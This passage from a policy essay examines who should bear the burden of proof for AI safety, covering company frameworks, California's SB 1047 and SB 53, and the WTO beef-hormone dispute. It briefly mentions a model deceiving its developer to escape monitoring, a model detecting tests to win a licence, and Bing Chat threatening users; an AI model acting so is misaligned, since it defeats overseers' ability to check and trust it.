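Raman and colleagues point out that tests can also hide such choices, because thresholds for what a model can do may include an unstated tolerance for risk. Anthropic's limit of 2.8, for example, depends on somebody's decision about how much extra help for a would-be attacker was acceptable, even though it looks like a measurement. Raman and colleagues recommend that companies leave a margin for uncertainty and that a wider group set the thresholds. They also favour "affirmative safety", under which the developer has to make the case that its system is safe.

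The companies partly accept this objection. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it offers published reasoning, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on common standards and support international ones, including standards on when development should slow or stop.

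The companies can also point to decisions that went against their commercial interests. Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests to guard against a danger it had not confirmed, and OpenAI gave up a launch. These decisions are good evidence that the frameworks have some effect, but weaker evidence that the thresholds are right, because the same people who cancelled one model approved the others, and outsiders rarely see the results that nearly changed a decision.

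Outside review helps most with errors of reasoning, such as the survey's 50% box, and less with the choice of threshold. METR could say that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, but under the policy two Anthropic executives still decide whether an inadequate argument is a reason to stop.

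## California's expert group and the dispute over how much evidence a law needs

In 2024, a bill in California, home to many of the leading AI developers, would have taken part of the release decision away from companies by prohibiting the release of some models. The governor then asked a group of experts for advice. The law that followed in 2025 requires companies to publish how they manage risk but leaves the release decision to them.

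### What SB 1047 asked developers to show

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale from a model that, acting with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

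Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down and a written safety protocol, including tests of whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed such a risk. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have sued.

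This was only half of a proof-of-safety rule. The developer would have carried the burden of production, so a developer that ran no tests would have broken the law even if nobody had shown any danger. But no official would have had to approve a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and prohibited the use of models only in extreme cases. To stop a release, the Attorney General would have had to sue and carry the claimant's usual burden of proof, so the developer would probably have won if the evidence was inconclusive.

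The bill also required "reasonable care", a common legal standard meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A developer can meet it without proving that its model will never cause harm. The bill used a marginal baseline, so it did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and wrote that any California-only approach had to rest on evidence and science.

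Newsom did not require a disaster to happen first, but he required more evidence than the legislature had and did not specify how much more. Meanwhile, developers could carry on as before, so the practical effect was the same as that of a proof-of-harm rule.

His most detailed objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it would have missed a small but dangerous model while applying strict rules to a large one doing harmless work. The legislature could have met that objection by changing which models the bill covered and keeping the duties it imposed. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, objected to the whole bill, saying it would have stifled innovation.

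Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it was not based on evidence. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

Newsom then turned to outside experts for the missing analysis. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models. Li co-led the resulting working group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

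### How the working group treated harms that had not happened

The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill but rejected the idea that only observed harms count as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They would also accept historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests such as red-teaming as evidence.

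The nuclear example supports less than it seems to, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory of the bomb, and no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do. The group's climate policy example is closer to AI because the forecast has a wide margin of error. The Stern Review, a study for the British government, estimated that climate change could cost 5% of global GDP a year, or up to 20% with wider damages, against about 1% for reducing emissions. By the earlier formula for costly measures, a measure that works fully and costs 1% is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above 20% at the lower damage estimate, or above 5% at the higher one. Bommasani and colleagues give no such figures for an AI catastrophe, so readers cannot calculate a threshold.

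Following the International AI Safety Report, the expert group divided the risks into two categories. The evidence was clear for fraud, bias and privacy violations, and growing but inconclusive for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk and adopt rules that would generate better evidence.

Some of that evidence became available while the group was revising its draft. The final version added Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but misstated the reason. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", when Anthropic had been unable to rule out that they *were* needed. As printed, the sentence means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary, which would be a reason to remove them. The context makes the intended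 meaning clear, but the error shows that a "cannot rule out" finding is easy to reverse by accident.

### Disclosure instead of proof of safety

The group summarised its approach as "trust but verify". Developers would publish how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders would check this information. The group also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It did not propose requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

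The group argued that the industry disclosed so little that it could easily improve. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it would cost little. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not cover information that nobody has. The group's two main examples of corporate secrecy, tobacco and oil, have the same limitation. Those companies had found evidence of harm and hidden it, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous.

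### What happened to the comments

The working group invited comments on its draft through an online form and received more than 60. Academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. In its final report, the group summarised the criticisms by topic and, citing the form's privacy terms, did not name anyone. Some commenters published their own submissions, including the AI Alliance in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

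The summary includes conflicting views. Some commenters thought that limits based on computing power were useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. Some objected that AI companies had been more open about safety than tobacco and oil companies were. A few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. The group's section-by-section list of changes shows that it strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone.

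The summary gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many commenters "some" refers to. The group left out the supportive comments for brevity and wrote that it "maintains different views" on many of the criticisms, but it did not address each one. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that the final report "incorporates public feedback", though it incorporates only some of it. Readers learn more about disagreement from this report than from the UN panel's first report, but all of it comes from outside the group, because the report records no disagreement among members.

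### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before passage, the bill was meant to carry out the working group's recommendations.

The law's main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standards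 for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks.

| | What a developer has to show | Who can challenge it | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | That it took reasonable care and tested for critical harms | An auditor and the Attorney General | The developer may release the model, and the state has to prove its case if it sues |
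| Working group | How it assesses and reduces risks | Independent evaluators and the public | The report proposes no rule |
| SB 53 | That it has published a framework and follows it | The state, through fines | The developer's own framework decides |

Suppose a developer's tests leave a 20% probability that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to decide whether this risk was unreasonable, knowing the state might argue in court that it was. Under SB 53, the developer has to publish a summary of the assessment and may then release the model, provided its own framework allows a 20% risk. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework or for making false statements about risk, but not for having a lax framework.

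SB 53 is also weaker than the working group's advice in several places. The group called independent assessment essential, but the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The group also advised against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The legislature used a revenue threshold anyway and raised it from $100 million to $500 million.

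The rules on incidents came closer to requiring proof of harm. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a dangerous model were stolen but not yet used, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading. When a reporting system leaves out near misses, officials learn about a danger only after someone has been hurt. The law makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

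Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the United States. The legislature had passed the stricter version a year earlier, so the politically relevant comparison may be with having no law. SB 53 did let the state enforce promises that companies could previously abandon, at least until a company rewrites its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days.

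### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

The California report was part of a wider argument. In 2024, one of its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, and 16 co-authors had published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that "highly committal" policies should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. A rule that is expensive and hard to reverse can do lasting damage if the danger turns out to be small, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before adopting it.

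In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for the companies or accepted funding from them. A government that waits for evidence will therefore get a biased sample.

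Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they think it strengthens the case for process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making developers register their models, assess the risks and report incidents. They list 15 such measures. In February 2025 the European Union had most of them, while the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for AI safety. SB 53 later brought versions of at least six to California, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

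Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of earlier industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is effective, but the sample is skewed. Tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change all proved to be real dangers, so in hindsight every request for more evidence about them looks like a delaying tactic. Honest sceptics would also have asked for more evidence about suspected dangers that came to nothing, but Casper and colleagues do not examine any of those.

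Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies that it did not disclose. Three of the five also worked on the California report: Li as a co-leader, Percy Liang as a senior adviser and Ion Stoica as a reviewer. That report, too, lists them only by university. A group that asks developers for transparency should have listed its own members' companies, though the ties do not refute the argument, and the California report recommended more disclosure than most companies were offering.

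By mid-2025 the two sides were recommending much the same measures. Bommasani and colleagues wanted "evidence-generating" policy, and Casper and colleagues wanted process rules. They still disagree about what should happen if several years of reports and assessments don't settle whether a system is dangerous. That outcome is likely for rare harms, since tests of ordinary size reveal little about them, as Kaur's calculations showed. Supporters of evidence-based policy would presumably still hold off on highly committal rules, and any danger would continue. Casper and colleagues have no answer either, because their case for acting without knowing the risks covers only process rules. Both proposals assign the burden of production to the developer but don't say who bears the burden of persuasion.

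### Why developers might carry the burden

The main argument for placing more of the burden on developers is that they have the information. Judge Weeramantry made the same argument about France in his dissent at the International Court of Justice, in a case about French nuclear tests under Pacific atolls in 1995. France held most of the data about the sites. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies his reasoning to AI, and also argues that the right to life obliges governments to regulate developers even though the probability of a catastrophe is unknown.

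No court has to follow Weeramantry's dissent, though its argument about information can still be persuasive on its merits. The court dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3 because the 1974 judgment that New Zealand wanted to reopen dealt with atmospheric tests, and the new tests were underground. The majority never decided who should carry the burden of proof.

It also understates the problem, because how much a developer knows depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting product dangers in writing, since opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $30 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If nobody else is likely to find the danger, a company that considers only its own losses saves an average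 of $7 million by not testing. But if it can't sell a $100 million product without the test, it will test. Placing the burden on the developer therefore gives it a reason to look for dangers it would otherwise prefer not to know about.

A separate question is which company should carry the burden of proof, since one firm often builds a model and another adapts it for hospitals or banks. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which suggests regulating the firm that adapts the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how weak regulation of that firm can backfire.

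In a simple case of their model, revenue equals the product's total safety, the two firms split the revenue equally, and each firm's cost is a quarter of the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2. Suppose a law requires the second firm to bring the product up to 1.6. The first firm can then add nothing and leave the second to add all 1.6 units. The first firm's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. If the law also required the first firm to add at least 1 unit, safety would return to 2. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both firms can leave both better off. The simple case leaves out the lawsuits and reputational damage that real firms also face, but the result is a reason not to regulate only the uses of AI.

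### When only compliant developers would take part

A regulator that cannot see inside an AI system might be able to design a test that unsafe developers would choose not to take. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this is possible. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its system performs in tests. The regulator wants every compliant developer, and no others, to expect a profit.

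Suppose a system must fail less than 1% of the time. The regulator charges developers $99,000 to enter and runs one randomly chosen test. A licence is worth $100,000 if the system passes and nothing if it fails. A developer whose system fails 2% of the time expects to receive $98,000, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. A developer whose system fails 0.5% of the time expects $99,500, so it enters. The regulator doesn't need to know either failure rate, because each developer acts on what it knows about its own system.

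Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a system that fails exactly 1% of the time counts as non-compliant. "Convex" means any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

Many reasonable rules fail the second condition. Suppose a system's error rate must be below 6% for men and below 6% for women. One model has error rates of 10% for men and 0% for women, and another has the reverse. Both break the rule. But a developer that sends each user to one of the two models at random has a 5% error rate for each group and passes. The regulator could exclude all such mixtures, but it would also exclude an honest developer whose single model has a 5% error rate for each group, because the test results look the same.

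The problem typically arises when a regulator uses a checklist and fails any system that misses one item. Company safety frameworks have this form, with separate thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and autonomy. A single weighted score would satisfy the theorem, but it would let a developer offset a dangerous result in biology with a good one in cybersecurity.

The result is also hard to apply to catastrophic risks. The scheme relies on developers knowing how often their systems fail, and they don't know this for rare disasters. The incentive also shrinks as the permitted failure rate falls. If the rate were one in a million, even a developer with a perfect system could expect to earn only about ten cents on a $99,000 fee. A model that detects it is being tested could also get its developer an undeserved licence. The method is better suited to frequent, measurable faults such as biased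 lending decisions.

### What the burden costs

If developers must show that their products are safe, useful products arrive later. People who would have benefited from a medical or scientific tool go without it during the months of testing, and those losses are harder to see than an accident. But waiting for proof of harm delays safety measures. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

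The burden is also heavier for small firms. A $5 million safety assessment costs half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.5% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Established companies might welcome a rule that keeps out competitors. Exempting small firms would remove this burden but could leave dangerous models untested, because a model's danger does not depend on its maker's revenue. It would be safer to keep the same standard for equally capable models and have the state pay for some of the testing.

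A legislature can place the burden of proof on the developer and set an achievable standard, such as reasonable care or a failure rate below a stated limit. The most common objection is that nobody can prove a negative, such as that a model will never help a terrorist, but this defeats only rules that require certainty. When failures are too rare to detect in any feasible number of tests, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, and supporters of such a rule should defend it as a ban.

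### Proposals since SB 53, and one before it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, places the burden differently. Raman and colleagues report that the second draft, from December 2024, asked developers to set out the conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed" because they could not keep the risk below an unacceptable level. This goes further than SB 53 because the developer has to commit to stopping at some point, though it still has a large part in deciding where that point is.

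The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. This rule requires proof of safety and sets an exceptionally high standard for it. Its effect also depends on how consensus is defined, because under a strict definition a few dissenting scientists could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely.

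In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Under an outright ban, the dispute is about whether a system has one of the listed traits rather than whether it is safe. If the list is too broad, the ban will produce false alarms, which is the complaint in Reason's title.

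Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something between disclosure and a ban in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. The inside evaluators would make the government less dependent on what developers choose to report. Amodei also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Neither side would have to prove anything to start the wait, and its fixed length would limit the delay caused by a false alarm. But if the evidence was still inconclusive when the wait ended, the government would have to decide whether uncertainty alone justified blocking the work.

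## Hormones in beef: the precautionary principle before a trade tribunal

Governments were arguing about whether uncertainty can justify a ban long before anyone proposed to ban an AI system. Supporters of the precautionary principle think it sometimes can, but they disagree about which side should bear the burden of proof. One long dispute over the principle concerned Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, which wanted to sell such meat in Europe, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first tribunal put the burden of proof on Europe. In 1998 an appeal tribunal corrected that but still ruled against Europe.

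### Which versions reverse the burden

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This rules out certainty as the standard of proof but does not shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wants a measure still has to show that such a threat exists and that the measure is worth its cost.

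In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version of the principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The text published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, begins much like the Rio Declaration, but it covers any threat of harm and doesn't ask whether measures are cost-effective. It then puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Only this sentence reverses the burden. Somebody must still point to a threat before the rule applies, so critics keep a burden of production while the proponent takes on the burden of persuasion. The statement sets no standard for what the proponent must show.

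The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the many versions into four:

| Version | What a regulator does under uncertainty | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | May regulate despite the uncertainty | The regulator, that there may be significant harm |
| Margin of safety | Keeps the activity below a level at which nobody has seen or predicted harm | The regulator, where that level lies |
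| Best available technology | Requires the best available protection | The proponent, that there is no appreciable risk, to escape the requirement |
| Prohibition | Bans the activity | The proponent, that there is no appreciable risk, to escape the ban |

The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle is a non-preclusion rule, meaning that scientific uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation. The Wingspread statement doesn't specify which precautions to take, so it could support either a technology requirement or a ban. A company that can't show its product is safe would pay for safeguards under a technology requirement, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but couldn't sell the product under a ban.

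### The ban and the first ruling

The dispute concerned six hormones that farmers give cattle to make them grow faster. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in cattle and people, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. By 1988 Europe had banned all six for growth promotion, for its own farmers and for importers.

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, lets a country protect its people more strictly than international standards do, but the country must base its measures on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada argued that Europe had not done so. The same three-person WTO panel heard both complaints and reported in August 1997.

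The WTO panel began with the usual rule that the complaining country must first make a prima facie case, one that would win if unanswered, and the burden then passes to the other side. But the panel also ruled that the SPS Agreement generally puts the burden of evidence on the country that imposes a measure. First, many of the agreement's duties begin with the words "Members shall ensure that". Second, a country must explain its measures to trading partners who ask. Third, the agreement presumes that a measure is lawful if it conforms to international standards, from which the panel inferred that a country must justify a measure that does not conform.

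For beef exporters, this amounted to a proof-of-harm rule. They could sell their meat unless Europe produced an assessment that showed a risk.

### A different burden and the same result

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, reversed that general ruling in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It saw no logical connection between a duty to ensure something and the burden of proving it in a dispute. It called the panel's third reason a non sequitur, because a presumption in favour of countries that follow international standards need not penalise those that don't. It said the panel should have checked for each provision whether the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case before asking Europe to prove anything.

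The correction did not save the ban, because the Appellate Body explained in a footnote that it had reviewed the record and was satisfied that the two countries had made their case on five of the hormones, even though the panel had not required them to. Europe itself had submitted much of the evidence against it, including a 1982 report by its own scientific advisers, reviews by a joint committee of two United Nations agencies, and the findings of a conference it had held in 1995. These mostly concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice, though the 1982 advisers had wanted more data on two of the synthetic ones. The studies that found a cancer risk concerned the hormones in general, not the small residues in meat.

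The evidence settled the narrow question before the Appellate Body, so it made no difference who carried the burden of proof. Europe had argued that the United States should have to show that the hormones were safe. The Appellate Body required the United States to show only that Europe had no risk assessment to support its ban, which an exporter can do by reading the importer's file. Nobody had to prove that the beef was safe, so the corrected burden was still far from the Wingspread rule. A dispute about who carries the burden therefore can't be settled without stating what they have to prove.

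The United States and Canada had approved the hormone MGA but declined to hand over any assessment of it, saying the material was confidential. Europe had only general research on related hormones. The Appellate Body noted an "almost complete absence of evidence" on MGA and upheld the finding that Europe had no risk assessment for it. Judge Weeramantry's argument that the burden should fall on whoever holds the information would have put it on the United States and Canada.

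Europe's argument about misuse was stronger. Even if the hormones were safe when farmers followed the rules, some farmers might break them without being caught. The panel had set this argument aside as a policy question. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that a risk assessment should cover "the real world where people live and work and die" as well as the laboratory. But Europe hadn't assessed the risk of misuse either. Its best document was a conference paper with a theoretical framework for studying the problem.

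The European Commission (1998) welcomed the ruling, noting that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. One was that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The Appellate Body doubted this because the ban also applied to Europe's own farmers. Europe still lost on the remaining conclusion, that the ban lacked an adequate risk assessment.

### What kind of uncertainty counts

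Europe had also argued that the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law. The United States called it an "approach", and Canada thought it might become a principle of law in future. The WTO Appellate Body considered it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide the question, and held that the principle could not override the requirement for a risk assessment.

The Appellate Body did find precaution reflected elsewhere in the SPS Agreement, above all in Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. A country relying on this article must seek the missing evidence and review its measure. Europe had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, so it was defending a permanent ban without claiming that the science was incomplete.

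The Appellate Body held that a country cannot base a measure on the uncertainty that always remains because science can never show that a substance will do no harm. Dr Ritter, one of the WTO panel's scientific advisers, had likewise said that nobody could promise that residues in meat posed zero risk, and no test could ever establish it, but that any risk approached zero. Under this rule, a "cannot rule out" finding would never be enough on its own to justify a measure, and neither would the UN panel's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees" about AI agents.

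But the Appellate Body also refused to set a minimum probability. It read the SPS Agreement's reference to the "potential" for harm as meaning possibility, not probability. A government therefore needs evidence about the particular hazard, however small. The test depends more on how specific the evidence is than on how likely the harm is, so a risk assessment panel could apply it to an AI system without agreeing on a probability of harm.

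### One expert's estimate

The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment can set out both mainstream scientific opinion and the views of scientists who disagree with it. It said that governments usually follow the mainstream, but that a responsible government may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

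It then rejected the divergent opinion that most helped Europe. Dr Lucier, another of the panel's advisers, had told a meeting of the experts that of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. He attributed perhaps several thousand of those cases to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs and plants. He estimated that one case would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens to make them grow.

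The WTO Appellate Body calculated that Lucier's estimate could mean up to 371 cancers in a European population of 371 million. The figure should have been about half that, since the estimate it quoted was for women. It held that the estimate could not outweigh the contrary studies, because Lucier had not based it on his own research into hormone residues in meat.

No survey of the population could have tested the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting one extra case per million when 110,000 per million already get the disease, a study would need about 1.5 trillion women in each group. The panel had noted that countries which allowed the hormones had no more health problems than countries which banned them. This was weak evidence, since an effect of the size Lucier suggested would not have shown up in that comparison. Dr André, a third adviser, had warned that the matter might not have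 been studied at all, or not for long enough.

Fully reversing the burden of proof could therefore have changed the result. If the exporters had been required to show that their meat caused fewer than one cancer per million women, they could not have used population data to do it and would have had to rely on laboratory evidence and arguments about dose. An AI developer who has to show that a very rare failure won't occur is in roughly the same position.

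The Appellate Body rejected Lucier's estimate because he had no study to support it, while other scientists had done studies, and not because he was one expert against four. The rejection was therefore fairer than it may look, and a minority view with its own data might have fared better.

### The 2008 ruling

Europe then launched 17 studies, and its scientific committee concluded that oestradiol-17β could both start and promote tumours. In 2003 Europe adopted a new law that banned oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five hormones provisionally. The United States and Canada kept the trade sanctions they had imposed after the first case, so Europe brought its own case against them.

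The new panel consulted six scientists. When they disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes chose the opinion it found most specific and best argued. On that basis it found Europe's assessment inadequate. In the WTO's *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body rejected this method, because a panel's task is to review a government's risk assessment and not to carry out its own. It set out what a panel should do:

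1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure.
2. Check that this comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous by the standards of its field, whether or not most scientists agree with it.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Decide whether the results of the assessment "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

A panel may ask experts to help with any of these steps, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

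The testimony of Dr Guttenplan, one of the six, shows what difference this makes. He wrote that Europe had done a thorough job of identifying the potential for harm, but that the evidence of actual harm was weak. At the hearing he agreed with two colleagues that the meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. His testimony counts against Europe if the question is whether the meat is dangerous, as the 1997 and 2008 panels had mostly asked, but it supports Europe on the question the Appellate Body wanted asked, which was whether Europe's assessment was respectable science.

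The scientists also disagreed about whether oestradiol has a harmless dose, as toxicologists had about dioxin. Europe assumed it has none, because the hormone may damage DNA, while the United States and Canada assumed it has one. Dr Cogliano told the panel that the evidence had demonstrated neither. A panel that follows the majority treats one of these assumptions as fact. Under the 2008 test, a government may start from either, so two governments can lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same studies.

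A determined government can usually find a respectable scientist who agrees with it, which weakens the test. The last two steps are supposed to prevent abuse, but they require judgments about coherence that a tribunal of trade lawyers may find hard to make. Lucier's estimate would probably still fail, because it lacked the scientific basis that the test requires first. By the same standard, a separate opinion setting out a dissenting AI panel member's evidence would support a government's case much better than a footnote that only recorded the disagreement.

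The 2008 panel had also left it unclear which side bore the burden of proof, because it presumed that each had acted in good faith and then declared that the two presumptions had "neutralized" each other. According to a WTO (2008) news item, Europe complained that the panel had made errors similar to those the Appellate Body had corrected ten years earlier.

Because there were so many errors and the facts were so strongly disputed, the Appellate Body did not rule on whether the oestradiol ban was lawful. ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a legal commentary, explains that the sanctions could continue until a tribunal found that Europe had complied. Both the ban and the sanctions therefore stayed by default. In 2009 the United States and Europe settled without a further ruling. Europe kept its ban and agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle.

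### Whether a strong principle forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle should be rejected because it "leads in no direction at all". If nobody may do anything that might cause harm until they have shown it to be safe, then nobody may regulate either, because regulations can cause harm too. Doing nothing isn't allowed either, since it also has risks. The objection doesn't apply to Rio. Sunstein's earlier article for the Cato Institute, *Paralyzing Principle*, defines the strong version as one that reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

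In the beef case, for example, Lucier had also told the first WTO panel that treated cattle produce leaner meat and that dietary fat is a risk factor for breast cancer, so eating the treated meat might on balance reduce the risk. Europe's own 1995 conference found that treated animals convert feed into meat more efficiently and so excrete less nitrogen and phosphorus, a small benefit to the environment. If exporters had to show that the hormones do no harm and Europe had to show the same of its ban, both would fail.

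Sunstein's argument is strong against a rule that forbids all risk. It is weaker against a rule that only allocates the burden of proof, because such a rule always produces a decision. The presumption of innocence, for example, does not paralyse courts, even though acquitting a guilty person is dangerous too. The objection does show that someone has to justify the choice of default. That requires comparing the harm from a miss with the harm from a false alarm, which the threshold formula does and the strong principle does not.

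Two philosophers have tried to repair the principle. Stephen Gardiner would have decision-makers avoid the worst outcome, as minimax does, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain beyond the cautious option, and can't accept how the other options could end. The threat must also be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters on either side. This is one answer to Jeffrey's complaint that nobody had explained when so much caution makes sense. It probably wouldn't justify the hormone ban. Europe may have cared little about gaining cheaper beef, but one extra cancer per million is not the kind of catastrophe Gardiner has in mind. An AI system that might escape human control is a better candidate if the threat is realistic, but experts dispute whether it is.

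Daniel Steel keeps a wider scope and requires precautions to be proportionate in two senses. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle a government uses to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. A rule against anything that might conceivably raise the risk of cancer fails this test, because it would forbid both the hormones and the ban. A rule that required animal evidence and a known mechanism might forbid oestradiol but allow the ban, since Lucier offered his point about fat only as a possibility. The second is efficiency, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. Europe would then have to explain why residue limits with inspections would not protect people as well as a ban.

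Both replies meet the objection, but Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to most ordinary hazards, and Steel's lets a government adjust the required evidence until the rule covers whatever the government wants to regulate. It would help if governments had to set the standard of proof before they saw which side it favoured.

### The opposite allocation

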